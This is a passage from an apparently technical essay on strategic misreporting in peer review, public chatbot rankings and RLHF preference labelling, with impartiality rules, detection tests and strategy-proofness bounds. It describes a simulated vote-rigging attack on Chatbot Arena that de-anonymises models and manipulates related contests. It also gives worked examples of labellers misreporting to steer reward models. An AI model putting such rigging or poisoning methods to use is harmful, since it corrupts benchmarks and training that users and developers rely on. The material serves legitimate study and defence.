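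These experiments show that incentives change what reviewers report, but they don't measure how often real referees act on those incentives. Scientists have reputations to lose and may care about their field, while the participants in the art game were drawing pictures for money. *Tactical Refereeing and Signaling by Publishing* (Popov, 2025) concludes from a theoretical model that peer evaluation must become less reliable when capacity is limited, though not necessarily because anyone intends it.

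### Why the motive decides the remedy

Barceló and colleagues cite strategic behaviour found in peer review as a reason to require strategy-proofness. But the requirement, as they and the designers of the $L(p,q)$ method state it, concerns reviewers who want the scores to be close to their own opinions, which is not what the reviewers who marked down their rivals in the art game wanted.

A reviewer with such a motive can copy the voter who, under majority judgment, gave candidate B a dishonest 0 so that candidate A would win. If a conference has one place left, he can win it for his own paper by giving a rival's paper a score low enough to pull its median below his own paper's score. The median limits how far he can lower the rival's score, but a small drop may be enough.

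What would remove his incentive is a rule under which his reviews have no effect on his own paper. Let $a_i(r)$ be 1 if the conference accepts reviewer $i$'s own paper when the reports are $r$, and 0 if it doesn't. A rule is *impartial* if

$$a_i(r_i, r_{-i}) = a_i(r_i', r_{-i})$$

for every reviewer $i$, all reports $r_{-i}$ by the others, and any two reports $r_i$ and $r_i'$ by reviewer $i$. A rule that averages scores can be impartial, and a rule that takes medians can fail to be.

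### Separating reviewers from their own competition

Stelmakh and colleagues cite a long line of work on impartial rules, including papers by Alon and colleagues in 2009 and Xu and colleagues in 2019. A simple way to build such a rule is to divide the participants into groups:

1. Divide the authors into groups, keeping co-authors together, and put each paper in its authors' group.
2. Send each paper only to reviewers from other groups.
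3. Decide how many papers to accept from each group before any reviews arrive.
4. Within each group, accept the papers with the highest scores until its places are full.

A reviewer in group A then scores only papers from outside A. His own paper competes only with other papers in A, and reviewers outside A score all of these papers, so nothing he writes can help or harm his own.

The third step stops a reviewer in group A from marking down the papers in group B to free up places for his own group, which he could do if the conference simply accepted the best papers overall. The first step matters because an author in a different group from her own paper could review its competitors. When chains of co-authorship connect most of a field, the organisers may be unable to form separate groups unless they excuse some authors from reviewing.

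The division also rules out some of the best matches between reviewers and papers. Suppose three specialists are the only people who understand one another's papers, and each paper needs two reviewers. Without groups, each specialist reviews the other two specialists' papers, giving six expert reviews. With two groups, at least two of the specialists must be in the same group and can't review each other, so non-experts have to write at least two of the six reviews.

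Using more groups reduces this problem. If the organisers divide people at random into $g$ equal groups, a given reviewer and author land in different groups with probability about $1 - 1/g$, so two groups rule out about half of all possible matches and ten groups rule out about a tenth.

But with more groups, fixing the number of places per group makes the conference turn down more good papers, because good papers don't spread evenly across groups. Suppose 1,000 people submit one paper each, the conference accepts 250, and the reviews are perfectly accurate. With two random groups and 125 places in each, the conference turns down about 5 of the best 250 papers on average. With ten groups and 25 places in each, it turns down about 16.

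Stelmakh and colleagues note that impartial rules also create more administrative work for organisers and lead reviewers to put in less effort. Under an impartial rule, a reviewer who cares only about his own paper has no reason to lie or to read carefully. They say these burdens are why many important processes, including conference peer review, used rules that were not impartial.

Impartiality also doesn't prevent two people from trading favours. If they review each other's papers, neither can help their own paper directly, but both gain by exchanging high scores. Organisers can prevent direct exchanges by splitting people into three groups, where A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A. This leaves only a third of the reviewers available for each paper, and three people, one from each group, could still arrange a trade.

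A reviewer may want her own paper accepted and also want the papers she reviews to get the scores she thinks they deserve. An organiser can deal with both motives by dividing people into groups and scoring each paper by the median of its reviews. This doesn't cover a reviewer who wants one of the papers she reviews to beat another, perhaps because a friend wrote it.

### Detecting strategic reviews

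Whether an impartial rule is worth its drawbacks depends on how much reviewers manipulate, which is hard to measure. A search for reviewers with unusually low scores would miss anyone who keeps a normal average by lowering the scores of strong papers and raising those of weak ones. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore designed a test for reviewers who rank papers instead of scoring them. It checks whether the rankings help the reviewers' own papers more than chance would explain.

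For each reviewer, the organiser compares the final position of the reviewer's own paper with the average position it would have had if the reviewer had ranked the assigned papers at random. If the paper finished 8th and would have finished 9th on average, the reviewer's ranking gained it one place. An honest ranking can also produce such a gain, so the organiser adds up the gains over all reviewers and repeats the calculation many times with made-up authorship, for example by pretending that reviewers wrote different papers. Honest reviewers ignore their own papers when they rank others, so their real total should be similar to the made-up totals. If the real total is higher than almost all the made-up ones, some reviewers are probably manipulating their rankings.

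Stelmakh and colleagues prove that the test's probability of a false alarm is no higher than a chosen level, such as 5 per cent. They assume that the organiser assigns papers at random, except to avoid conflicts of interest, and that honest reviewers' errors are unrelated to the papers they wrote.

To try out the test, they needed examples of manipulation. They recruited 55 students from a graduate course on artificial intelligence and told them to manipulate, because in real grading many students would have refused to cheat. Each student played one of 20 authors whose papers had values from 1 to 20. The students knew the value of their own paper and four others, and ranked those four. In the first four rounds the other players were computer programs that ranked papers truthfully, and in the fifth they were other students who were also trying to manipulate.

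In the first round, about half of the students whose strategy the researchers could classify reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96 per cent had learned to put their closest competitors at the bottom and the papers that posed no threat at the top. For example, a student whose paper had a value of 10 would rank papers with values of 16, 12, 7 and 2 in the order 2, 16, 7, 12.

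The researchers then repeatedly drew 20 of the 55 students, one for each role in the game, and ran the test with a false-alarm limit of 5 per cent. They ran it both with and without an impartial ranking for comparison, such as an instructor could supply. This is how often it detected the manipulation:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an impartial ranking | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
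| Without one | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

Without an impartial ranking, the test did little better than chance in some rounds and worse in others. It measured each student's gains against rankings by other manipulators, and strategies that work against honest reviewers don't necessarily work against manipulators. The researchers attribute the low 9 per cent figure to an unlucky assignment of papers in round 5. In simulations with many random assignments, the test with an impartial ranking also detected that round's strategies at a useful rate.

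The test is most practical where a reliable impartial ranking exists for a sample, such as one year of a course, since an organiser who has one for all the papers has little need for reviewers. It detects only successful manipulation, and it shows that a group contains manipulators without identifying them. Because the researchers told the students to manipulate, the experiment does not measure how many would have done so unprompted.

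### Rigged votes in a chatbot ranking

People who rank AI systems can have similar incentives. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks the models by these votes, and a high position is valuable advertising. Like the reviewer who wants a rival to fail, someone promoting a model wants it to win whatever they think of its answers.

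Hiding the models' names has a similar purpose to dividing reviewers into groups, since voters can't favour a model they can't recognise. But models can sometimes be recognised from their answers. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify them and then simulated rigged voting. They used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to avoid corrupting the live site's ranking, and had warned the site about the threat in September 2024.

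A rigger who votes dishonestly only when the promoted model appears makes slow progress, because any one model appears in only about 1 per cent of contests. Min and colleagues cite an estimate that gaining one place this way takes more than 10,000 votes. They found that a rigger who also votes dishonestly in the other contests can raise a model's rank with hundreds of votes. In one simulation, rigging moved a model up 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it up one.

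Votes on other models can change a model's rating because the site fits all the ratings together, using the same logistic formula as a standard reward model. Suppose model T has won half of its contests against model A and has never met model B, and A has won half of its contests against B. All three then have the same rating. If A's share of wins against B rises to 60 per cent, A and T both end up about 0.41 points above B, although nobody has cast a new vote on T.

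A few hundred votes are less than 0.1 per cent of 1.7 million, so each one barely changes the ratings. The ranking is more sensitive because it isn't continuous. When two models have almost the same rating, a tiny change in the ratings can reverse their order. Limiting each voter's influence on the ratings therefore doesn't prevent jumps in the ranking.

Chatbot Arena already had several safeguards when Min and colleagues wrote their paper. It looked for bots and unusual voting patterns, and discarded votes if a model had revealed its name. They think a daily limit on votes from each internet address could stop a campaign that needs over 10,000 votes, but would be less effective against one that needs a few hundred. They tested several defences and concluded that the site needs stronger ones. Their simulations show what rigging could achieve, but aren't evidence that anyone has rigged the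 real ranking.

### Ratings without a settled opinion

People often give unreliable feedback without acting strategically. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* found in experiments inconsistency, bias and differences in strictness among people who judged the quality of reviews, even though their judgements had no consequences for the reviewers.

The same is true of the ratings used to train language models. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), examines two public datasets. In PRISM, people rated models' answers, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were, both on a 100-point scale. When the same person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms.

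The second figure overstates the problem, because it includes pairs in which one prompt was more harmful than the other. When both prompts meant the same thing, their ratings differed by more than 15 points in about 29 per cent of cases and by more than 30 points in about 17 per cent. One person gave a 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and a 0 to the same request in different words.

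Ghafouri and colleagues also found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave very different ratings to the same answer to the same prompt. They attribute 25 of these to the person having no real opinion. One person, for example, rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, they think the person formed an opinion on the spot and gave weight to different considerations each time. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

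Strategy probably doesn't explain such contradictions, because someone who wanted to push the result up would have given the greeting a high rating every time. Carelessness may explain some of them, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies remained among people who had passed attention checks. Age, education, politics and other personal traits predicted almost none of the differences in consistency, so organisers can't avoid the problem by choosing different people.

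### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Errors tend to cancel out in a large group when they are equally likely to go in either direction, but those in PluriHarms didn't appear to. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median of an inconsistency measure, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

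The original verdicts may still have been right. The measure compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as weapons, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who rates three prompts on the same theme 90, 90 and 90 therefore looks more consistent than someone who rates them 20, 60 and 90, even if the second person has correctly noticed that one prompt is mild. So removing "inconsistent" raters may remove some who make finer distinctions and leave those who consider everything on a theme harmful.

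The verdicts also come from a discontinuous rule. In simulations with panels of five, Ghafouri and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if most raters scored it above 50, so a small change in one rating could reverse a close verdict. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew panels only from the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. They didn't compare this with removing half of the raters at random, which would also have changed some close verdicts. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters leads to better reward models.

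Strategy-proofness can't repair such data, because a single rating is the same input to any aggregation rule whether or not the rater meant it. A majority vote between "harmful" and "not harmful" is strategy-proof for raters who want the verdict to match their own view, but random answers can still change the result. Suppose three raters with settled opinions rate a prompt at 40, 60 and 80, and two others answer more or less at random. If those two answer 10 and 20, the median is 40 and the verdict is "not harmful", but if they answer 70 and 90, the median is 70 and the verdict is "harmful".

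Continuity doesn't help much either. It guarantees only that the median is off by no more than the largest error in the ratings, and that error is large when the same person rates the same thing at 10 and 100.

A strategy-proof rule makes the ratings easier to interpret. Because nobody can gain by misreporting, an organiser who sees someone contradict themselves can look for other causes, such as a confusing question, a lapse of attention or having no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing people 5 to 8 per cent of the items a second time. In their example, 500 repeated ratings at 50 cents each add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

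Repeated items show whether someone's ratings are stable, but not whether they are honest, since a person who always exaggerates is also consistent. If an organiser then discards inconsistent raters, this filter becomes part of the aggregation rule and can reward misreporting. Under the measure used for PluriHarms, a rater who wants strict rules on weapons could rate every prompt about weapons 100 and rate everything else normally. She would look perfectly consistent on that theme, while someone who rated each prompt on its merits would be more likely to be discarded.

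## Can one labeller steer a model trained on pooled comparisons?

A labeller who compares pairs of answers can't exaggerate in any single comparison, but her choices on some pairs affect how the trained model treats other pairs. Under the standard method, she can gain by choosing dishonestly. How far she can move the model depends on how evenly the other labellers are split and how hard the developers optimise the model for the fitted reward.

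### From comparisons to Borda scores

The formula that standard reward models use for a labeller's choices is called the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the probability that she prefers answer $y$ to answer $z$ is $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. Developers fit the reward $r$ by minimising the *logistic loss*

$$\sum \log\bigl(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\bigr),$$

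which has one term for each comparison. Here $y^+$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y^-$ the one she rejected. A term is about 0.13 if the preferred answer has the higher reward by 2 points, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the rejected answer is 2 points ahead.

Each comparison pushes the two rewards apart, with a force that is never more than 1 and weakens as the preferred answer's lead grows. When labellers disagree, the rewards settle where these forces balance. If two-thirds of labellers prefer A to B and there are no other answers, A's reward ends up higher than B's by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, because $\sigma(\ln 2) = 2/3$.

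For more than two answers, let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of labellers who prefer $y$ to $z$. Assume that there is unlimited data, that every pair comes up equally often, and that $r$ may give each answer any number at all. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{z \ne y} \sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(z)\bigr) \;=\; \sum_{z \ne y} P(y \succ z).$$

Dividing the right-hand side by the number of other answers gives the *Borda score* of $y$, the chance that a random labeller prefers $y$ to a randomly drawn alternative. Adding $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ to both sides extends the sum on the left to all answers, making it $\sum_z \sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. This sum is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so the answer with the higher Borda score always gets the higher reward.

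The same order results if each labeller ranks the answers and gives each one a point for every answer below it. This is the Borda count, which Borda intended only for honest men. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in the June survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the balance equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF and concluded that labellers have an incentive to misreport their preferences. The survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues deals mainly with honest preferences, and An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, still list strategic manipulation as an open problem.

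### How to game a Borda score

Suppose two labellers rank four answers A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. The third labeller can make B win by moving A to the bottom of her ranking:

| Third labeller's report | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: B, A, C, D | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Misreport: B, C, D, A | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The labeller already prefers B to A, so she answers that comparison truthfully. She lies about how A compares with C and D, two answers that nobody wants. A's Borda score adds up all of its comparisons, so these lies lower it by two points.

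In the reward model, her misreport turns a lead of 0.69 for A into a lead of about 0.44 for B. With honest reports, the loss has no minimum, because everyone prefers A and B to C and D, and the fit keeps improving as the rewards for C and D fall. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with such cases by adding a small penalty on large rewards. With honest reports, A's lead approaches 0.69 as this penalty shrinks.

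A labeller may have a strong reason to misreport her preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students a great deal. A Borda score depends on how many people prefer an answer, so someone who always picks the answer she prefers can't show how much it matters to her. But she can give her favourite more of an advantage by lying about its closest rival.

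The lie can also backfire. Suppose the other two labellers rank the answers C, A, B, D and A, C, B, D. If the third is honest, A beats C by 7 points to 6. If she moves A to the bottom, C beats A by 7 to 5, and she gets her third choice instead of her second. Labellers rarely see one another's rankings, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests that not knowing how others voted may reduce the incentive to manipulate.

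Her success also depends on which pairs the developers choose, because, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the fitted reward depends on the comparisons in the dataset. Suppose the developers draw both answers of each pair from a pool. The misreport in the first example works only if C and D make up more than a third of that pool, because B overtakes A through comparisons with them. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. If the pool fills with rewordings of C, lying about C becomes more effective.

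Many developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. The misreport in the table would then fail, since A still beats each of the others by two votes to one. But the Copeland rule isn't strategy-proof either, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to it.

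The link with Borda scores also weakens when the reward function can't set each answer's reward independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues showing that when rewards are linear in a fixed list of features, the fitted reward can rank one answer above another even though every labeller prefers the second. Under such a restriction, a label on one pair can also change the rewards of answers the labeller never saw.

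### Two labellers with linear rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues work with linear rewards of this kind. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a known list of features $\phi(x,y)$, and labeller $i$'s true reward is the inner product $\langle \theta_i, \phi(x,y) \rangle$, where $\theta_i$ lists how much she values each feature. The developers choose the pairs of answers she sees, and her labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with $\theta_i$ or, if she is strategic, with some other list $\tilde\theta_i$.

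Write $D_i(\theta)$ for the labels that labeller $i$ gives when she answers according to $\theta$, and $D_{-i}$ for everyone else's labels. The training method turns all the labels into a *policy* $\hat\pi$, a trained model that chooses answers. Let $J_i(\hat\pi)$ be the average reward of its answers by her true values. The method is strategy-proof if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[J_i\bigl(\hat\pi(D_i(\theta_i), D_{-i})\bigr)\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[J_i\bigl(\hat\pi(D_i(\tilde\theta_i), D_{-i})\bigr)\bigr]$$

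for every labeller, every alternative $\tilde\theta_i$ and all possible labels from the others. The expectation averages over the randomness in her own labels. The definition considers only misreports that imitate some linear reward, so even a method that satisfies it might be open to stranger patterns of answers.

Their first example has two labellers, two features and two possible answers. Say the features are thoroughness and friendliness. Labeller 1 cares only about thoroughness, so $\theta_1 = (1, 0)$, and labeller 2 only about friendliness, so $\theta_2 = (0, 1)$. Answer a has features $(1/2, 1/2)$ and answer b has $(3/4, 0)$. With enough data, a method that estimates each labeller's values and maximises the total reward sees these numbers:

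| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, honest | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeller 2, honest | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Labeller 1, reporting (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total with the misreport | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both labellers are honest, the method chooses a and each gets 1/2. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike friendliness, the method chooses b, which gives her 3/4 and labeller 2 nothing. The true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

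The misreport needs only a modest change in her labels. She would pick b over a about 56 per cent of the time if she answered honestly, and about 68 per cent of the time if she answered according to $(1,-1)$. The same change would also work on a single reward fitted to everyone's labels. If both labellers compare the two answers equally often, b's overall share of wins rises from 47 to 53 per cent, so b overtakes a.

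Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example against Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximises a cautious estimate of the labellers' combined reward. They show that MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller, has the same weakness. Suppose labeller 2 instead values both features at 1/2. Answer a gives both labellers 1/2, while b gives them 3/4 and 3/8, so MaxMin-RLHF chooses a. If labeller 1 reports $(1,-1)$, she appears to get 0 from a, and MaxMin-RLHF switches to b.

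### How much damage one labeller can do

In that example, one labeller's misreport reduces the total reward by a quarter. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct cases in which a single strategic labeller eliminates almost all of it. In one case of this kind, there are eleven labellers and three features. Ten of the labellers value only the first feature, each at 0.1. Labeller 1 values only the second, at 1, and nobody values the third. Answer a has features $(0.9999, 0, 0)$ and answer b has $(0, 0.01, 0.99995)$.

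With honest labels, a has a total reward of 0.9999 and b has 0.01, so Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses a. If labeller 1 claims to value only the third feature, and to value it at 1, b's total reward appears to be 0.99995 and b narrowly wins. Her own reward rises from 0 to 0.01, while the true total falls by 99 per cent. Replacing the 0.01 with a smaller number, and adjusting the other features to match, brings the proportional loss as close to 100 per cent as one likes.

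The example relies on large differences in how strongly people feel. The method caps the overall size of the values each labeller can report, here at 1. Labeller 1 reports values at the cap, while the other ten honestly report values a tenth that size. If the other ten cared as much as she claims to, the reported total for a would be about 10, and she couldn't change the choice.

Kleine Buening and colleagues define social welfare as the average reward per labeller, but this proof uses the sum. With averaging, the fall from 0.9999 to 0.01 becomes a fall from about 0.09 to 0.0009. The proportional loss is the same, but in examples of this type the absolute loss per labeller shrinks as the number of labellers grows.

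A reward fitted directly to pooled labels gives each labeller less room for such claims, because the most she can do is pick the same answer every time. With $k$ labellers who each supply the same number of labels for every pair, she can change an answer's share of wins by at most $1/k$. This can still decide a close contest. In the example with eleven labellers, the other ten are almost indifferent and pick b about 47.5 per cent of the time. If labeller 1 always picks b, b's overall share rises above half.

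### The price of strategy-proofness

If misreporting can do this much harm, a developer might look for a method that rules it out completely. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for $k$ labellers, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the social welfare that the best policy would achieve. More data doesn't help. The proof turns any such training method into a voting rule:

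1. Give every candidate in an election a matching answer with a feature of its own, so that a labeller can value each answer independently.
2. Turn each voter's ranking into rewards of 1 for the first choice, just under 1 for the second, and almost 0 for the rest, in the same order.
3. Run the training method on these rewards and elect the candidate whose answer it chooses.

If a voter could gain by misreporting her ranking, she could also gain as a labeller by misreporting her rewards. So if the training method is strategy-proof, the voting rule is too. If the voting rule also doesn't use chance, then by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem either a dictator decides or at most two candidates can ever win.

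A method that always follows one labeller, the dictator, can choose an answer with a low total reward, and so can a method that lets only two answers ever win. Suppose there are ten labellers, and the dictator likes X best and Y almost as much, while the other nine like Y best and X least. The dictator's method chooses X, with a total reward of about 1, although Y would give almost 10. If only two answers can ever win, all ten labellers may rank two other answers highest, and the total can then be close to 0 instead of 10.

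The bound also applies to methods that use chance. Suppose each of the ten labellers has a different favourite, but all share a second choice that they like almost as much. Choosing a random labeller's favourite gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost 10. By Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance, a strategy-proof method can mix such choices only with rules that confine the outcome to two fixed answers. If there are enough possible answers, some answer has very little chance of winning under those rules, and it may be the one that everyone ranks second.

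When rewards can't be negative, requiring strategy-proofness need not reduce the total reward by more than a factor of $k$, the number of labellers. Picking a labeller at random and using her favourite answer is strategy-proof if the developers know everyone's true or reported rewards. Each labeller gets her best possible result with probability $1/k$, so the expected total reward is at least $1/k$ of the best possible total.

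Kleine Buening and colleagues present the factor of $k$ as a worst case, so it is a poor guide to the loss in a typical group. If all labellers want the same thing, even letting one labeller dictate the policy produces the best result. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested a strategy-proof rule that in effect lets a randomly chosen person decide. On people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, the rule lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare, although they also prove that its worst-case loss is unbounded.

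Developers can also accept a weaker guarantee. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes strict strategy-proofness as typically too restrictive for learning from preferences, and offers a method that only limits what groups can gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median-based, approximately strategy-proof method that avoids the factor of $k$ by restricting the problem.

### How hard the model chases the reward

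The Borda score determines the order of the rewards. How much a change in that order matters depends on the final stage of training, where a penalty keeps the model close to the original. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of this stage as

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, equal to 1 divided by the weight of the penalty. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by 0.1, training multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.1 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 148 when $\beta = 50$.

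Suppose 100 labellers compare answers a and b equally often, the other 99 are evenly split, and the original model gives the two answers equally often. One labeller who always picks b instead of always picking a raises b's share of wins from 49.5 to 50.5 per cent. This changes the trained model as follows:

| $\beta$ | b's probability if she always picks a | b's probability if she always picks b |
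|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 45% | 55% |
| 50 | 27% | 73% |
| 500 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

Near an even split, one labeller out of $k$ can change the reward gap by about $4/k$, so she can multiply the odds by about $e^{4\beta/k}$. Her power therefore depends on the ratio $\beta/k$. With 10,000 labellers and $\beta = 50$, she could multiply the odds by only 1.02.

At any finite $\beta$ the probabilities change continuously with the rewards, although they can change very fast. In the limit of large $\beta$, the model always gives the answer with the highest reward, so it switches abruptly when another answer overtakes it. The ranking of models on Chatbot Arena also jumps when one model's score overtakes another's.

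A small $\beta$ smooths the result but doesn't make it strategy-proof. In the Borda example, suppose the original model produces A, B, C and D equally often. With $\beta = 10$, the third labeller's misreport raises B's probability from 0.1 per cent to about 99 per cent. With $\beta = 1$, it still raises B's probability from 33 to 50 per cent, while A's falls from 67 to 32 per cent. After the misreport, C has 14 per cent and D has 3.

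Whether she gains from misreporting at $\beta = 1$ depends on how much she likes the other answers. If B is worth 1 to her, A 0.2, C 0.1 and D nothing, her expected reward rises from 0.47 to 0.58. If B is still worth 1 but A is worth 0.9 and C and D nothing, it falls from 0.93 to 0.80, because the misreport makes the model give bad answers more often. Weak optimisation therefore removes the incentive to misreport for only some labellers.

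Wojtowicz and colleagues identify an exception in which pooled training is strategy-proof. In their model, rewards are linear and the trained system chooses between pairs of options drawn the same way as the training pairs. It picks each option with its Bradley–Terry probability instead of always picking the one with the higher reward. Labellers give all-or-nothing labels, always picking the option they prefer.

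The Borda example shows why labellers do best to rank honestly here. If the system chooses between random pairs of the four answers, the balance equation implies that it picks each answer with probability proportional to its points. A labeller's ranking gives the answers 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so she does best to rank them in the order she values them. The third labeller values the answers at 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Weighted by the points she gives, these values add up to 3.5 if she is honest and 3.2 if she moves A to the bottom. The same misreport helped her at $\beta = 1$ when the model chose from all four answers at once.

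A chatbot can give a vast range of answers, so its task is closer to choosing from all four answers than to choosing between two. Developers may also optimise it more strongly than the exception allows. If labels are partly random, as Kleine Buening and colleagues assume, labellers gain by exaggerating even when the system chooses between two answers. For example, a labeller who would honestly pick b 56 per cent of the time does better by picking it every time.

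## How can such training be made harder to game?

For $k$ labellers, no strategy-proof training method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the achievable welfare. Researchers have tried to get around this limit by restricting what labellers can want or what the model can do, by tolerating small gains from misreporting, and by making people pay for their influence.

### Medians of estimated rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. A maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE, is the list of values that makes a labeller's answers most probable. Each of the $k$ labellers compares $n$ pairs of answers, and each answer has $d$ features. Rewards are linear, as before, and $\theta_i$ lists how much labeller $i$ values each feature. The method has four steps:

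1. Compute an estimate $\hat\theta_i$ for each labeller from her own comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence set $C_i$ round each estimate, large enough that it very probably contains the values she answered by.
3. Take one list of values from each confidence set and compute their coordinate-wise median. Doing this for every possible choice gives a set of possible medians.
4. Work out each policy's average reward under the possible median that is worst for it, and choose the policy for which this reward is highest.

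Suppose friendliness is the only feature, and a model's average friendliness can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Three labellers value friendliness at an estimated 0.6, 0.1 and −0.5, each with a margin of error of 0.2. The median could then be anything from −0.1 to 0.3. In the worst case, the friendliest model has a reward of −0.1 and the least friendly one −0.3. A neutral model always has a reward of 0, so the method chooses it. If more data shrank the margins to 0.05, the median would certainly be positive, and the method would choose the friendliest model.

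If the developers knew everyone's values exactly, only the sign of each median would matter, so with an odd number of labellers the method would amount to a majority vote on each feature.

### Why the method needs a box

The guarantee relies on what Kleine Buening and colleagues call the hyperrectangle assumption. Let $z_\pi$ list the average value of each feature across policy $\pi$'s answers. The assumption is that the attainable values of $z_\pi$ fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. A policy can then have the highest or lowest attainable average for one feature without limiting the averages it can have for the others.

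Because rewards are linear, the best policy in such a box sets each feature to the top of its range if its median is positive and to the bottom if its median is negative. A labeller who likes friendliness always wants more of it. Exaggerating how much she likes it doesn't change the sign of her value, and pretending to dislike it can only make the policy less friendly.

Without a box, a labeller can gain by misreporting even if the developers estimate everyone's values perfectly. Suppose the model can only choose between answer a, with a thoroughness of 1/2 and a friendliness of 1/2, and answer b, with 3/4 and 0. Three labellers value thoroughness and friendliness at (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0). The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so answer a gets a reward of 0.45, answer b gets 0.375, and the method chooses a. The first labeller slightly prefers b. If she reports (1, 0), the median for friendliness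 drops to 0, and the method chooses b.

The assumption also excludes the cases used to prove the $1/k$ limit. In that proof, every answer has a feature of its own, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely, and the attainable lists can't form a box. Similar conflicts arise in language models, since no answer can be both as thorough and as brief as possible.

### What the median method guarantees

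With limited data, a labeller can still gain a little by answering dishonestly. In the friendliness example, suppose the second labeller's true value is 0.1. If she answers honestly, she gets the neutral model and a reward of 0. If she answers as though her value were 0.5, the median is certainly positive, and she gets the friendliest model and a reward of 0.1. She can gain only because the data leave the sign of her value in doubt, which happens only when the value is small compared with the margin of error.

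Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, labeller $i$ gains no more than

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Ignoring the logarithm, the possible gain is of order $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The number $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly the labeller's pairs cover the ways in which models can differ:

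$$\kappa_i=\max_\pi\sqrt{z_\pi^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}z_\pi},\qquad \Sigma_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n x_{ij}x_{ij}^{\top}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in her $j$th pair. In the friendliness example, $\kappa_i$ is 1 if the answers in each pair differ by 1 in friendliness, and 10 if they differ by 0.1. She can't influence $\kappa_i$, because it depends on the pairs and not on her labels.

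The constant can be large because the proof multiplies the bound by $2+e^R+e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 5 for $R=1$ and 150 for $R=5$. When labellers have strong preferences, they choose the same answer almost every time, so their choices reveal little about how strong those preferences are.

The second bound concerns the welfare that the method loses compared with the best policy, $\pi^*$. If labellers are honest, the average loss per labeller is at most

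$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;c\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

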